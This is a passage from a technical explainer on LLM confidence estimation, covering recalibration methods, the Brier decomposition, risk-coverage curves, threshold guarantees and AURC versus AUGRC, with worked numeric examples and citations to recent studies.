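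The correction is also imperfect. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) tested 17 measures on human data and found that many depend strongly on task performance. *Measuring metacognitive performance* (Guggenmos, 2021) used data from 6,912 people and found no measure that was independent of task performance.

### More than two possible answers

Meta-d′ has a more basic limitation, because the theory behind it describes a choice between two alternatives. The evidence for four options doesn't fall on a single scale with a midpoint, and an open-ended question has no fixed alternatives. A researcher can still run the calculation by treating "correct" and "incorrect" as the two alternatives, but *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) shows that d′ and meta-d′ then come from the same table of confidence against correctness, so their ratio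 stays near 1 however good or bad the confidence is.

Another option is to change the task. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called Decoupling Metacognition from Cognition, which turns each multiple-choice item into a choice between two answers and then computes a ratio much like the M-ratio. This fits the theory better, but the result applies to an easier test than the original.

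Cacioli instead uses normalised information, which works for any number of options. Entropy measures uncertainty, and for right-or-wrong labels it is largest when accuracy is 50%. The measure is the share of this uncertainty that the confidence score removes:

normalised information = (entropy of the labels − average entropy once the confidence is known) ÷ entropy of the labels

Models A and B from the first section are both 90% accurate and perfectly calibrated, and the labels for each have an entropy of 0.469 bits. Model A gives every answer the same score, so its confidence removes none of this uncertainty and the measure is 0. For model B, the entropy is 0.141 bits among the answers scored 0.98 and 0.680 bits among those scored 0.18. The weighted average is 0.195 bits, so the confidence removes 58% of the uncertainty. Model B's AUROC is 0.90.

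Normalised information requires bins, and chance inflates it on small samples, much as it inflates ECE. To correct for this inflation, Cacioli subtracts the average value obtained after shuffling the scores 2,000 times. The measure also does not do what the M-ratio attempts, because it compares the information in the confidence scores with all the uncertainty about correctness, including uncertainty that no confidence score could remove. In Cacioli's data, it ranked the models in the same order as AUROC.

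### When a better grader changes the order

The same study shows how much AUROC depends on the correctness labels. Cacioli tested four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 8,000 open-ended factual questions at seven temperatures, which produced 224,000 answers. The confidence score was the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. A program marked an answer correct if its text matched an accepted answer exactly or closely.

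The program often rejected correct answers that appeared inside longer sentences. Compared with 1,200 human judgments, it missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. The rates differed because some models wrote longer sentences than others. Cacioli changed the rule to accept any response that contained an accepted answer word for word, which raised agreement with the human graders from 0.76 to 0.86. The table shows the results for the 5,000 TriviaQA questions at a temperature of 1.

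| Model | Accuracy, old grader | Accuracy, new grader | AUROC, old grader | AUROC, new grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.427 | 0.560 | 0.855 | 0.792 |
| Llama 3 8B Base | 0.428 | 0.478 | 0.839 | 0.847 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.543 | 0.584 | 0.831 | 0.833 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 0.600 | 0.627 | 0.747 | 0.760 |

Mistral fell from first place to third in AUROC, while the other three models barely changed. The likely reason is that its wordy correct answers had low confidence scores and had been labelled as errors, which made low confidence look like a good sign of error. An earlier version of the paper had reported that less accurate models had more informative confidence. Cacioli withdrew that claim because the relation weakened on TriviaQA and disappeared on the other dataset.

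In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli had already found that the grader missed 30% of correct answers, but argued that this would not affect the order of the conditions because a model is equally wordy at every temperature. That argument may hold for one model at different temperatures, but it does not hold across models. The new labels still contain errors, since 18% of the answers that the improved grader rejects are correct, and this share also varies between models.

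Comparing letters avoids this mistake, but errors in the answer key can also lower AUROC, because a confident correct answer marked wrong has a higher score than nearly every answer marked right. On GPQA Diamond, a model with 20 errors and an AUROC of 0.80 would drop to about 0.76 if an error in the key turned its most confident correct answer into a 21st error. Lucky guesses also lower AUROC, because no score can predict them.

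## Why good calibration and good ranking come apart

ECE depends on the values of the confidence scores, while AUROC depends only on their order, so a model can do well on one and badly on the other. The usual recalibration methods change the values substantially but barely change their order, so they can produce a low ECE without making it easier to tell wrong answers from right ones.

### Four combinations

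Suppose four models each answer 100 questions and get 60 right. ECE in this table uses ten equal-width bins.

| Model | Confidence scores | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0.9 for 50 answers (45 right), 0.3 for the other 50 (15 right) | 0 | 0.81 |
| G | 0.6 for every answer | 0 | 0.50 |
| H | 0.9 for every right answer, 0.8 for every wrong one | 0.38 | 1 |
| J | 0.9 for every answer | 0.30 | 0.50 |

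Model H ranks perfectly but has the worst ECE of the four. Its confidence is off by 0.1 on each of its 60 right answers and by 0.8 on each of its 40 wrong ones, for an average of 0.38. Model J has a lower ECE even though its scores contain no information about which answers are right.

Models H and J also differ in how much a repair can improve them. Replacing 0.9 with 1 and 0.8 with 0 makes model H perfect on both measures. For model J, a repair can only replace 0.9 with another single value, and the best one, 0.6, turns it into model G. The Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 is close to model J because its ranking is nearly random. Giving all its answers a score equal to its accuracy would remove nearly all of its ECE but would not help anyone find its errors.

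Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful than calibration once a model is in use. But there is a good argument that AUROC matters more to someone who has labelled answers, because poor calibration is often easy to fix and poor ranking is not.

### Four methods of recalibration

All four methods start with a calibration set, a group of questions with known answers that the researcher keeps separate from the test. The researcher uses these questions to fit a function that turns old scores into new ones, then applies it to the scores of the test answers without changing the model.

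Temperature scaling divides every logit by a number T before the softmax. In the earlier question about minerals, the four letters had logits of 5, 2, 3 and 4, which gave the top letter a renormalised probability of 0.64. With T = 2, the logits become 2.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, and the probability falls to 0.46. A T above 1 reduces overconfidence, and a T below 1 reduces underconfidence. The usual choice is the T that gives the correct options in the calibration set the highest probability overall. The top letter stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change.

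Platt scaling needs only the score and the correctness label. It fits an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers, a and b:

new score = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(a × old score + b)))

With four options, temperature scaling can never lower the top option's probability below 0.25, but Platt scaling can, because its intercept b shifts all the scores up or down.

Isotonic regression assumes only that accuracy doesn't fall as confidence rises. It sorts the answers by score and computes the accuracy at each score. Where a higher score has a lower accuracy than the score before it, it merges the two groups and gives both their combined accuracy, repeating until accuracy never falls as the score rises. In the ten invented answers, answer 8 (scored 0.65) is right and answer 7 (scored 0.70) is wrong, so both get 0.50.

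Histogram binning divides the scores into bins and replaces each score with the accuracy of its bin.

The next table shows three of the methods applied to the ten answers. Temperature scaling is missing because it requires the probabilities of the options the model did not choose.

| Answer | Label | Original score | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression | Histogram binning, five bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
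| 1, 2 | 1, 1 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 3, 4 | 1, 0 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 7 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 9 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean confidence | | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| ECE, five bins | | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0 | 0 |
| AUROC | | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.79 |

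All three methods bring mean confidence down to the accuracy of 0.60. The two ECE values of zero are too low, because the functions were tested on the same answers used to fit them. On new answers, ECE would be above zero.

Platt scaling preserves the order of the answers whenever a is positive, so AUROC stays the same. Isotonic regression never reverses the order of two answers, but it does create ties. Here the ties replace pairs that were in the wrong order, which raises AUROC, but this gain also comes from testing on the same answers used for fitting. Histogram binning ties answer 4, an incorrect answer, with answers 1 and 2, which had ranked above it.

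Histogram binning can even reverse the order of the scores. With ten bins closed on the right, answer 6 is alone in its bin and gets a 1, while answers 3, 4 and 5 share the next bin up and get 0.67. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, group histogram binning with the methods that preserve score order in one place, but elsewhere advise against it because it destroys the order within each bin. The ten answers support that advice.

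### How temperature scaling reorders questions

Temperature scaling keeps the order of the options within a question, but it can change the order of the questions when they are ranked by confidence. Dividing the logits by T is the same as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1. For example, T = 0.5 squares each probability before rescaling.

| Question | Option probabilities | Top score at T = 1 | Top score at T = 0.5 |
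|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60, 0.40, 0, 0 | 0.60 | 0.36 ÷ 0.52 = 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.58, 0.14, 0.14, 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.336 ÷ 0.395 = 0.85 |

In question 1, the top option has one strong competitor, and squaring the probabilities leaves much of that competitor's share intact. In question 2, the remaining probability is spread over three weak options, and squaring nearly eliminates them. The swap improves AUROC if the answer to question 2 is right and the answer to question 1 is wrong, and worsens it if the reverse is true.

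A T above 1 has the opposite effect and moves questions with one strong rival option up the ranking. In a three-option example from Rabanser and Papernot, the logits (−2, −3, −3) and (0, −0.1, −3) produce top scores of 0.576 and 0.512 at T = 1. At T = 3, the scores become 0.411 and 0.428, so the second question now ranks higher.

Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2023) state in *Self-Evaluation Improves Selective Generation in Large Language Models* that AUROC cannot be manipulated simply by temperature scaling, because it measures ranking. This is not strictly true for the top score of four options, but it is true for a score based on two, such as the probability of "Yes" against "No", because the top score then depends only on the difference between two logits.

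Rabanser and Papernot accept that swaps happen but argue that they affect very few inputs, since two scores are equal only at isolated temperatures. This argument is weak because the order stays reversed after the scores cross, so it only matters whether they cross between T = 1 and the chosen T. In the table's example, they have already crossed at T = 0.9, where the scores are 0.61 and 0.62. Experiments would have to show how often this happens in practice.

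### Evidence from image and text classifiers

*Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (Le-Coz, Herbin and Adjed, 2024) compares recalibration methods on image and text classifiers. It simplifies the task by fitting each method to the top score and whether that prediction was correct, instead of recalibrating every class separately. The table shows averages for four ResNet image classifiers, which choose among 1,000 classes, and for two sizes of the language model T5, which decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Isotonic regression and histogram binning use the simplified version.

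| Method | ECE, ResNet | AUROC, ResNet | ECE, T5 | AUROC, T5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.153 | 0.842 | 0.070 | 0.832 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.027 | 0.859 | 0.028 | 0.833 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.008 | 0.841 | 0.007 | 0.831 |
| Histogram binning | 0.006 | 0.836 | 0.004 | 0.755 |

Histogram binning had the best ECE and the worst AUROC in both cases, and it lowered AUROC for most of the models Le-Coz and colleagues tested. They attribute this to binning, which reduces a continuous score to about ten values and so loses fine distinctions. They recommend histogram binning for calibration, but temperature scaling or isotonic regression when a system must rank its answers.

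They also report that isotonic regression gave the best AUROC overall, but that result is for the version that recalibrates each class separately. This version can change which class scores highest, so its AUROC is computed on a partly different set of answers. When applied to the top score alone, isotonic regression left AUROC almost unchanged.

Temperature scaling improved the ranking of some image classifiers. The AUROC of ResNet-50 rose from 0.805 to 0.859, which suggests that swaps are not always very rare. But ResNet-50 was an unusual case. Its severe underconfidence gave it an ECE of 0.41, and its probability was spread over 1,000 classes. For the two smallest ResNets, AUROC fell by about 0.001.

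Rabanser and Papernot measured ranking differently, by comparing each model with an ideal one that answers all the questions it gets right before any it gets wrong. The selective-classification gap is the difference in accuracy between the two when both answer the same share of the questions. If the model in the ten-answer example answered only its six highest-scored questions, it would get five right and the ideal model would get all six, so the gap at that share is 0.17. Averaging the gap over all shares gives a single number.

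They tested three image classifiers on photographs from 100 classes. Temperature scaling lowered ECE for all three but left the gap largely unchanged. The gap shrank most when they averaged the predictions of five separately trained networks, because disagreement among the networks adds information that a single score lacks.

A further experiment suggests that a single network often contains information about its errors that its confidence doesn't reflect. Rabanser and Papernot trained a small second network to predict the first network's errors from its internal features. On the 100-class photographs, the second network's advantage over the first network's confidence grew as training went on, with or without temperature scaling. It had almost no advantage over the averaged predictions of five networks.

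### How far this carries over to language models

The mathematics applies to any confidence score, but the large gain for ResNet-50 probably does not carry over to multiple-choice tests. With only three classes, temperature scaling changed the average AUROC of the T5 models by about 0.001. On a task with ten topics, the same number of options as most MMLU-Pro questions, the largest change among four language models was 0.003. The correction may also go in the opposite direction. ResNet-50 needed a T below 1, but an overconfident language model needs a T above 1, which moves a different kind of question up the confidence ranking.

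Rabanser and Papernot also ran a small test on MMLU and ARC-Challenge with the open-weight model Gemma 3 4B. Temperature scaling again lowered ECE without reducing the gap, while combining five fine-tuned copies of the model lowered both. The larger Gemma 3 12B had an average gap of 0.082 on MMLU, compared with 0.107 for the 4B model. Rabanser and Papernot describe this work as preliminary, and it covers only one model family, but the results agree with those for text classifiers.

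Small benchmarks limit the choice of calibration method. If a researcher uses half of GPQA Diamond for calibration, ten bins hold about ten answers each, and at an accuracy of 0.7 the value assigned to each bin has a standard error of about 0.14. Temperature scaling is safer because it estimates only one parameter.

Stated confidence comes without logits for the options, but a lookup table can recalibrate it by replacing each stated value with the model's accuracy on the answers given that value. For GPT-5.2 in Dai and Wang's tests, the table would replace 95 with 0.85. AUROC depends only on how the values rank the answers, so it changes only if two stated values have the same accuracy or the higher one has the lower accuracy.

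Any such correction depends on the questions used to fit it. The earlier model gave 0.75 to every history and mathematics answer. A correction fitted to history questions would raise that score to 0.90, making the model even more overconfident in mathematics.

### The Brier score

The Brier score responds to both calibration and ranking, so it is a natural candidate for a single measure of confidence. For right-or-wrong answers, the formula is:

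Brier score = average of (confidence − label)²

The squared differences for the ten answers add up to 1.895, so the Brier score is 0.19 (lower is better). Answer 4, which was wrong but scored 0.90, contributes 0.81 of the 1.895.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that reporting the true probability gives the best expected score. If an answer has a probability p of being right and the model reports q, then

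expected score = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

Only the first term depends on q, and it is zero when q equals p. ECE can be zero even when q differs from p. Suppose half of a model's answers have a 90% chance of being right and the other half have a 50% chance. Reporting 0.9 and 0.5 gives a true calibration error of zero, but so does reporting 0.7 for every answer. The expected Brier score is 0.17 in the first case and 0.21 in the second.

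A decomposition that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973 separates the two properties:

Brier score = calibration − resolution + base-rate uncertainty

- Calibration is the weighted average of the squared gaps between confidence and accuracy in each bin, so lower is better.
- Resolution is the weighted average of the squared differences between each bin's accuracy and overall accuracy, so higher is better.
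- Base-rate uncertainty is overall accuracy × (1 − overall accuracy), which does not depend on the confidence scores.

With five bins, the ten answers give 0.04 − 0.09 + 0.24 = 0.19. The formula is exact only when all the scores within each bin are equal, but here the discrepancy is less than 0.001. With a separate bin for each distinct score, the result is 0.14 − 0.19 + 0.24, also 0.19. The total can be calculated without bins, but the first two terms depend heavily on the choice of bins and have the same noise problems as ECE.

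### One number for two properties

The decomposition also shows why the Brier score can't replace ECE and AUROC. This table includes model A from the first section, which gives every answer a score of 0.9.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration | Resolution | Base-rate uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| F | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
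| G | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| H | 0.60 | 1 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| J | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.33 |

Model A has the best Brier score only because it is more accurate, since its scores don't separate right answers from wrong ones at all. Model G's scores are equally useless for ranking, yet it has a better Brier score than model H, which ranks perfectly, because the calibration term outweighs what H gains from resolution.

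The Brier skill score is 1 minus the ratio of the Brier score to base-rate uncertainty, which removes the advantage that accurate models have in the raw score. Higher is better, and model A gets 0 while model F gets 0.38. But model H gets −0.09 and still ranks below model G, because the skill score still combines miscalibration, which is easy to repair, with poor ranking, which is hard to repair.

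The Brier score is most informative for comparing two confidence scores for the same answers, because base-rate uncertainty is then identical and any difference comes from calibration and resolution. If the researcher first recalibrates both scores on a separate set of questions, the calibration terms should be small and the difference should mostly reflect resolution. After recalibration, model H would have a Brier score of 0, while model G would stay at 0.24.

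## Using confidence to decide when not to answer

In selective classification, a system answers a question when its confidence score reaches a threshold and abstains otherwise. When it abstains, it may pass the question to a person or to a more expensive model. The right threshold depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

### The risk-coverage curve

Two numbers describe a selective classifier at a given threshold:

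coverage = questions answered ÷ all questions

selective risk = wrong answers given ÷ questions answered

Plotting selective risk against coverage for every threshold gives the risk-coverage curve. The table traces it for the ten invented answers.

| Threshold | Coverage | Wrong answers given | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 1.0 | 4 | 0.40 |
| 0.50 | 0.9 | 3 | 0.33 |
| 0.65 | 0.8 | 2 | 0.25 |
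| 0.70 | 0.7 | 2 | 0.29 |
| 0.75 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.17 |
| 0.85 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 0.90 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.95 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

Abstaining on half of the questions cuts the risk from 0.40 to 0.20. But raising the threshold from 0.75 to 0.90 increases the risk from 0.17 to 0.25, because the system stops giving answers 5 and 6, which are right, but still gives answer 4, which is wrong. Avoiding every error means abstaining on eight of the ten questions.

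Tied scores limit which coverages are possible. No threshold gives a coverage of 0.3 here, because answers 3 and 4 have the same score. The problem is much worse for stated confidence. In Dai and Wang's tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro reported 100 for 68% of its answers, so a system set to answer only half of those questions would have to choose among the tied answers at random.

### The threshold that follows from the costs

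Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs c points and abstaining earns 0. If an answer has a probability p of being right, giving it earns on average

p × 1 − (1 − p) × c

This is better than abstaining when it is above 0, which means p + pc > c. The best rule is therefore to answer if

p > c ÷ (1 + c)

Suppose a correct answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer loses c points, and declining to answer scores 0. With c = 1, the system should answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. With c = 2, it should answer when its probability of being right is above 2/3, and with c = 9, when it is above 0.9. With c = 0, as in an ordinary accuracy score, it should always answer.

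The rule requires the probability that an answer is right, but the system only has a confidence score. If the scores are calibrated, the system can use them as probabilities. The next table shows the results of applying three rules to the ten answers with c = 2.

| Rule | Right answers given | Wrong answers given | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 6 | 4 | −2 |
| Answer if the score is above 2/3 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
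| Answer if the score is at least 0.75 | 5 | 1 | 3 |

The last two rules differ only on answer 7, which is wrong but has a score of 0.70. No threshold gives more than 3 points on these answers. But the 0.75 threshold was chosen using the same ten labels used to calculate its points, so it would probably do worse on new questions.

Models F, G, H and J from the previous section show how much calibration and ranking each contribute. Each answers 100 questions and gets 60 right, and c is again 2.

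| Model | ECE | AUROC | Points with a threshold of 2/3 | Points with the best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0 | 0.81 | 35 | 35 |
| G | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| H | 0.38 | 1 | −20 | 60 |
| J | 0.30 | 0.50 | −20 | 0 |

The theoretical threshold is the best one for models F and G because they are calibrated. Model H gives its wrong answers a score of 0.8, so a threshold of 2/3 accepts them all. Any threshold between 0.8 and 0.9 would reject them all and earn the full 60 points. Model J cannot earn more than 0 because no threshold separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

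Ranking the answers well is therefore enough when labelled questions are available to fit the threshold. The last column depends only on the order of the answers, so a recalibration that preserves the order cannot improve it. Without labelled questions, only the theoretical threshold is available, and how well it works depends on calibration. Calibration also helps when the penalty for an error, c, varies between questions, because the same calibrated scores work for every value of c, while a threshold has to be fitted separately for each.

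Some users set a maximum risk instead of a penalty for each error. Plaut and colleagues note that if a calibrated model answers only when its confidence exceeds 1 − ε, each answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong. This is stricter than necessary if the limit applies to the average over all answers given. Suppose calibrated scores are spread evenly from 0.5 to 1 and the limit is 10%. A threshold of 0.9 gives a risk of 5% and a coverage of 20%. Lowering the threshold to 0.8 raises the risk to 10% and the coverage to 40%, although some of the added answers have almost a 20% chance of being wrong.

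### A threshold from twenty questions

Plaut and colleagues tested how many labelled questions are needed to set a threshold. They used 14 chat models and five multiple-choice benchmarks, including ARC-Challenge and MMLU. For each model, they drew 20 questions at random, found the answer-letter probability that worked best as a threshold on those 20, and applied it to the rest. The table shows the average number of points per 100 questions with c = 2.

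| Model | Answering everything | With abstention | Questions left unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 60.0 | 65.2 | 9.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 35.2 | 46.5 | 42.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.7 | 27.0 | 61.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | −24.3 | 10.3 | 52.0% |
| Mistral 7B | −29.4 | −1.5 | 49.6% |
| Falcon 7B | −112.9 | −2.7 | 95.2% |

Falcon 7B improved the most, but its result is the least impressive. A system that never answers scores 0, so any model with a negative score can improve just by declining every question. A better test is whether the model beats both 0 and its own score when it answers everything. Nine of the 14 models passed this test. The other five, including Mistral 7B, would have scored higher by never answering.

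With c = 1, abstention helped much less. GPT-4 Turbo rose only from 73.3 to 73.6 points, and Llama 3 70B stayed at 56.8 because its fitted threshold did not reject any answers. This makes sense because at c = 1 abstaining raises the expected score only when an answer is more likely wrong than right, and accurate models give few such answers. No model's average score fell, but some scores on individual benchmarks did. Mistral 7B dropped from 41.9 to 35.2 points on ARC-Challenge because it abstained on 40% of the questions, many of which it would have answered correctly.

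Fitting the threshold on twenty questions worked almost as well as fitting it on half of the dataset. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 27.0 points with twenty questions and would have scored 27.6 with half of the dataset. Ten questions were less reliable. With c = 2, they did not improve GPT-4 Turbo's score and lowered Mixtral 8x7B's from 7.1 to 4.9. The models are old, but the experiment supports the idea that a threshold fitted to a few labeled questions can make overconfident confidence scores useful.

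### Thresholds with a guarantee

A good average result does not guarantee that a hospital's or bank's own threshold will keep errors below a set limit. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) let the user specify a maximum risk and a small probability δ of exceeding it. Their method then uses labelled data to find a threshold that meets both requirements.

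Some methods for choosing a confidence threshold compute an upper confidence bound on the true risk at each candidate. The Clopper-Pearson bound is the highest true risk at which a sample would have at least a probability δ of containing as few errors as observed. Suppose a threshold lets through 500 labelled answers, of which 35 are wrong. The observed risk is 7%, and with δ = 0.05 the bound is 9.2%, so the threshold meets a 10% risk limit. The method then chooses the threshold with the highest coverage among those that meet the limit.

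Hoeffding's inequality gives a simpler bound:

observed risk + sqrt(log(1/δ) ÷ (2 × questions answered))

For the same 500 answers this is 12.5%, so the threshold would fail. The Clopper-Pearson bound is usually better because it uses the exact distribution of the number of errors.

Small calibration sets can't certify a low limit on risk. The threshold of 0.75 for the ten answers gives one error in six, but the upper bound on its risk is 58%. Even with no errors, a system must answer 29 labelled questions to certify a limit of 10% and 59 to certify 5%, and half of GPQA Diamond is only 99 questions.

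In *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, Dong and Shinnou (2026) tested both bounds on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice benchmark. They measured uncertainty with semantic entropy, which reflects how much ten sampled responses disagree in meaning. They split the data in half 100 times, each time fitting the threshold on one half and measuring the risk on the other. These are their results with the Clopper-Pearson bound.

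| Model | Risk when answering everything | Limit | Average risk | Average coverage | Splits with no valid threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 16.8% | 10% | 9.2% | 86.5% | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 16.8% | 5% | 4.4% | 66.1% | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.1% | 10% | 9.0% | 60.8% | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.1% | 5% | 4.1% | 39.1% | 0 |
| Vicuna 13B | 34.7% | 10% | 7.1% | 13.2% | 0 |
| Vicuna 13B | 34.7% | 5% | 5.5% | 4.1% | 86 |

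The guarantee covers the whole procedure, including the cases where no threshold passes, as the last row illustrates. Vicuna 13B got a threshold in only 14 of the 100 splits, and the average risk in those 14 was above the limit. When valid thresholds are rare, the ones that pass tend to be those whose risk was low by chance on the calibration data.

Luck is also a problem when a method tries many thresholds, because each has a small chance of passing when it shouldn't and these chances add up. Dong and Shinnou prove their guarantee for K thresholds fixed in advance, each tested with δ/K in place of δ. In the experiments, however, they use the full δ and describe this as fixed-sequence testing, which needs no such correction because it tests thresholds in a set order and stops at the first failure. Their published algorithm continues after a failure, checking every score in the calibration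 data and keeping the last one that passes. The measured risks are mostly below the limits, but the proof does not cover the procedure that produced them.

### When the questions change

These guarantees hold even when the scores are not calibrated, although a poor score reduces coverage. They require the calibration questions and future questions to be exchangeable, which in practice means that both come from the same source. The model, prompt and sampling settings must also stay the same.

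Suppose that at a fixed threshold a system answers 80% of easy questions with a risk of 4%, and 40% of hard questions with a risk of 20%. If the share of hard questions rises, the system's overall coverage falls and its overall risk rises.

| Share of hard questions | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 9.3% |
| 80% | 48% | 14.7% |

With the new mix of questions, the risk is well above the 10% limit that the threshold met during calibration, although the system handles each kind of question exactly as before. Even with the original mix, the risk on hard questions was twice the limit. The drop in coverage from 60% to 48% can serve as a warning, because an operator can measure coverage without knowing which answers are right.

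In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) tested conformal risk control on three open-weight models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. This method derives guarantees from held-out data without assuming a particular distribution for the scores. Their version chooses a threshold using the Clopper-Pearson bound. When they changed the mix of easy and hard questions, the error rate under a single threshold exceeded the 10% limit in up to 47% of trials.

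Even without a change in the mix, the risk under the single threshold exceeded 10% in 9% to 11% of trials on ARC-Challenge, although δ allowed only 5%. Salem and colleagues attribute this to the small calibration set of about 586 questions. This explanation is doubtful because the Clopper-Pearson bound is valid for any sample size, and a small sample only makes it more conservative. A more likely cause is that they chose among 100 thresholds without correcting for multiple testing. They also counted a violation whenever the measured risk on the test half exceeded 10%, which can happen by chance when the true risk is lower.

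The proposed remedy is a separate threshold for each group of questions, with a correction for the number of groups. On ARC-Challenge, this eliminated violations of the risk limit for Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B in all 500 trials, but coverage for Qwen3-4B fell from 85% to 48% as risk fell from 7.0% to 1.8%. A risk so far below the limit means that the system abstained on many questions it could have answered without exceeding the limit.

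The groups are also somewhat artificial, since "hard" means that the model's own confidence was low. Salem and colleagues therefore repeated the test using another model's scores to measure difficulty, and the single threshold still failed. On MMLU-Pro, the three models were too weak to answer a useful share of the questions at a 10% limit, so the researchers raised the limit to 30% for some comparisons.

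### Averaging over all thresholds

Researchers who compare confidence scores often don't know which threshold a future user will choose, so they usually report the area under the whole risk-coverage curve (AURC). This is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. Answers 3 and 4 in the ten-answer example have the same confidence score, and the AURC is 0.19 if answer 3 is ranked before answer 4 and 0.22 if it is ranked after.

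A single tie matters this much because AURC gives great weight to confident errors. An error ranked first raises the selective risk to 100% when the system answers one question, to 50% when it answers two, and so on. In a list of N answers, an error at rank k adds

(1/k + 1/(k + 1) + … + 1/N) ÷ N

to AURC. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, consider this weight excessive. They replace selective risk with generalised risk, which divides the wrong answers given by all questions instead of by the questions answered. At a coverage of 0.5, the ten answers have a selective risk of 0.20 but a generalised risk of 0.10. The area under this new curve is called AUGRC. The table shows how much one error among 1,000 answers adds to each area.

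| Rank of the error | Added to AURC | Added to AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0075 | 0.0010 |
| 10 | 0.0047 | 0.0010 |
| 100 | 0.0023 | 0.0009 |
| 500 | 0.0007 | 0.0005 |
| 900 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

AURC weights an error at the top of the confidence ranking about eleven times as heavily as one in the middle, while AUGRC weights it only twice as heavily.

AUGRC follows from accuracy and AUROC. To average over all levels of coverage, pick one answer at random and use its score as the threshold. Then pick a second answer at random. AUGRC is the probability that the second answer is wrong and still gets past the threshold, which can happen in two ways:

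- The first answer is right and the second is wrong, with a probability of accuracy × (1 − accuracy). The wrong one ranks higher with a probability of 1 − AUROC.
- Both answers are wrong, with a probability of (1 − accuracy)². Either is equally likely to rank higher, so the second gets past the threshold half the time.

Adding the two gives

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × accuracy × (1 − accuracy) + (1 − accuracy)² ÷ 2

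For the ten answers, AUGRC is 0.1875 × 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.16 ÷ 2 = 0.045 + 0.080 = 0.125. If a user picked the coverage at random, 12.5% of all questions would get a wrong answer on average. Random scores would give 0.20, and a perfect ranking would give 0.08. Unlike AURC, AUGRC always improves when accuracy or AUROC rises and the other stays the same.

Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six image datasets. Switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the three best methods on five of the six. On one dataset, a method with lower accuracy and a worse ranking of its predictions got the better AURC score, because a few of the other method's 446 errors were very confident. The images behind these errors were ambiguous or mislabeled. Errors in a multiple-choice answer key could easily have the same effect.

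The changed rankings show that the choice between AURC and AUGRC matters, but not which is better. AURC's emphasis on confident errors suits someone who plans to answer only the few questions with the highest confidence, since those are the only errors they will see. But the risk at their planned coverage would be even more relevant. Traub and colleagues also recommend using a fixed operating point for a specific application and AUGRC for comparing methods in general.

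### Why AUROC alone cannot choose a system

AUROC does not account for accuracy. Even with perfect ranking, a model with 60% accuracy can answer at most 67% of the questions at 10% risk. A model with 90% accuracy can answer all of them at that risk, even if its scores are random.

Two scores with the same AUROC can rank answers differently even when accuracy is also equal. The AUROC section described two scores for a model with 800 right and 200 wrong answers, both with an AUROC of 0.75. The first ranks 100 of the wrong answers last, and the second ranks 400 of the right answers first.

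| | First score | Second score |
|---|---|---|
| Selective risk at 40% coverage | 11.1% | 0% |
| Selective risk at 90% coverage | 11.1% | 18.5% |
| AURC | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| AUGRC | 0.06 | 0.06 |

AUGRC is the same for both scores because it depends only on accuracy and AUROC. The second score has the better AURC, but it is the wrong choice for a user who needs to answer 90% of the questions.

*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* compares three confidence scores for small open-weight models on ARC-Challenge. The first averages the token log-probabilities of each option's text and the second sums them, both before a softmax over the options. The third, self-verification, is the probability of "True" for the answer chosen by the averaged version. The table shows the selective risk at two levels of coverage.

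| Model | Coverage | Averaged | Summed | Self-verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
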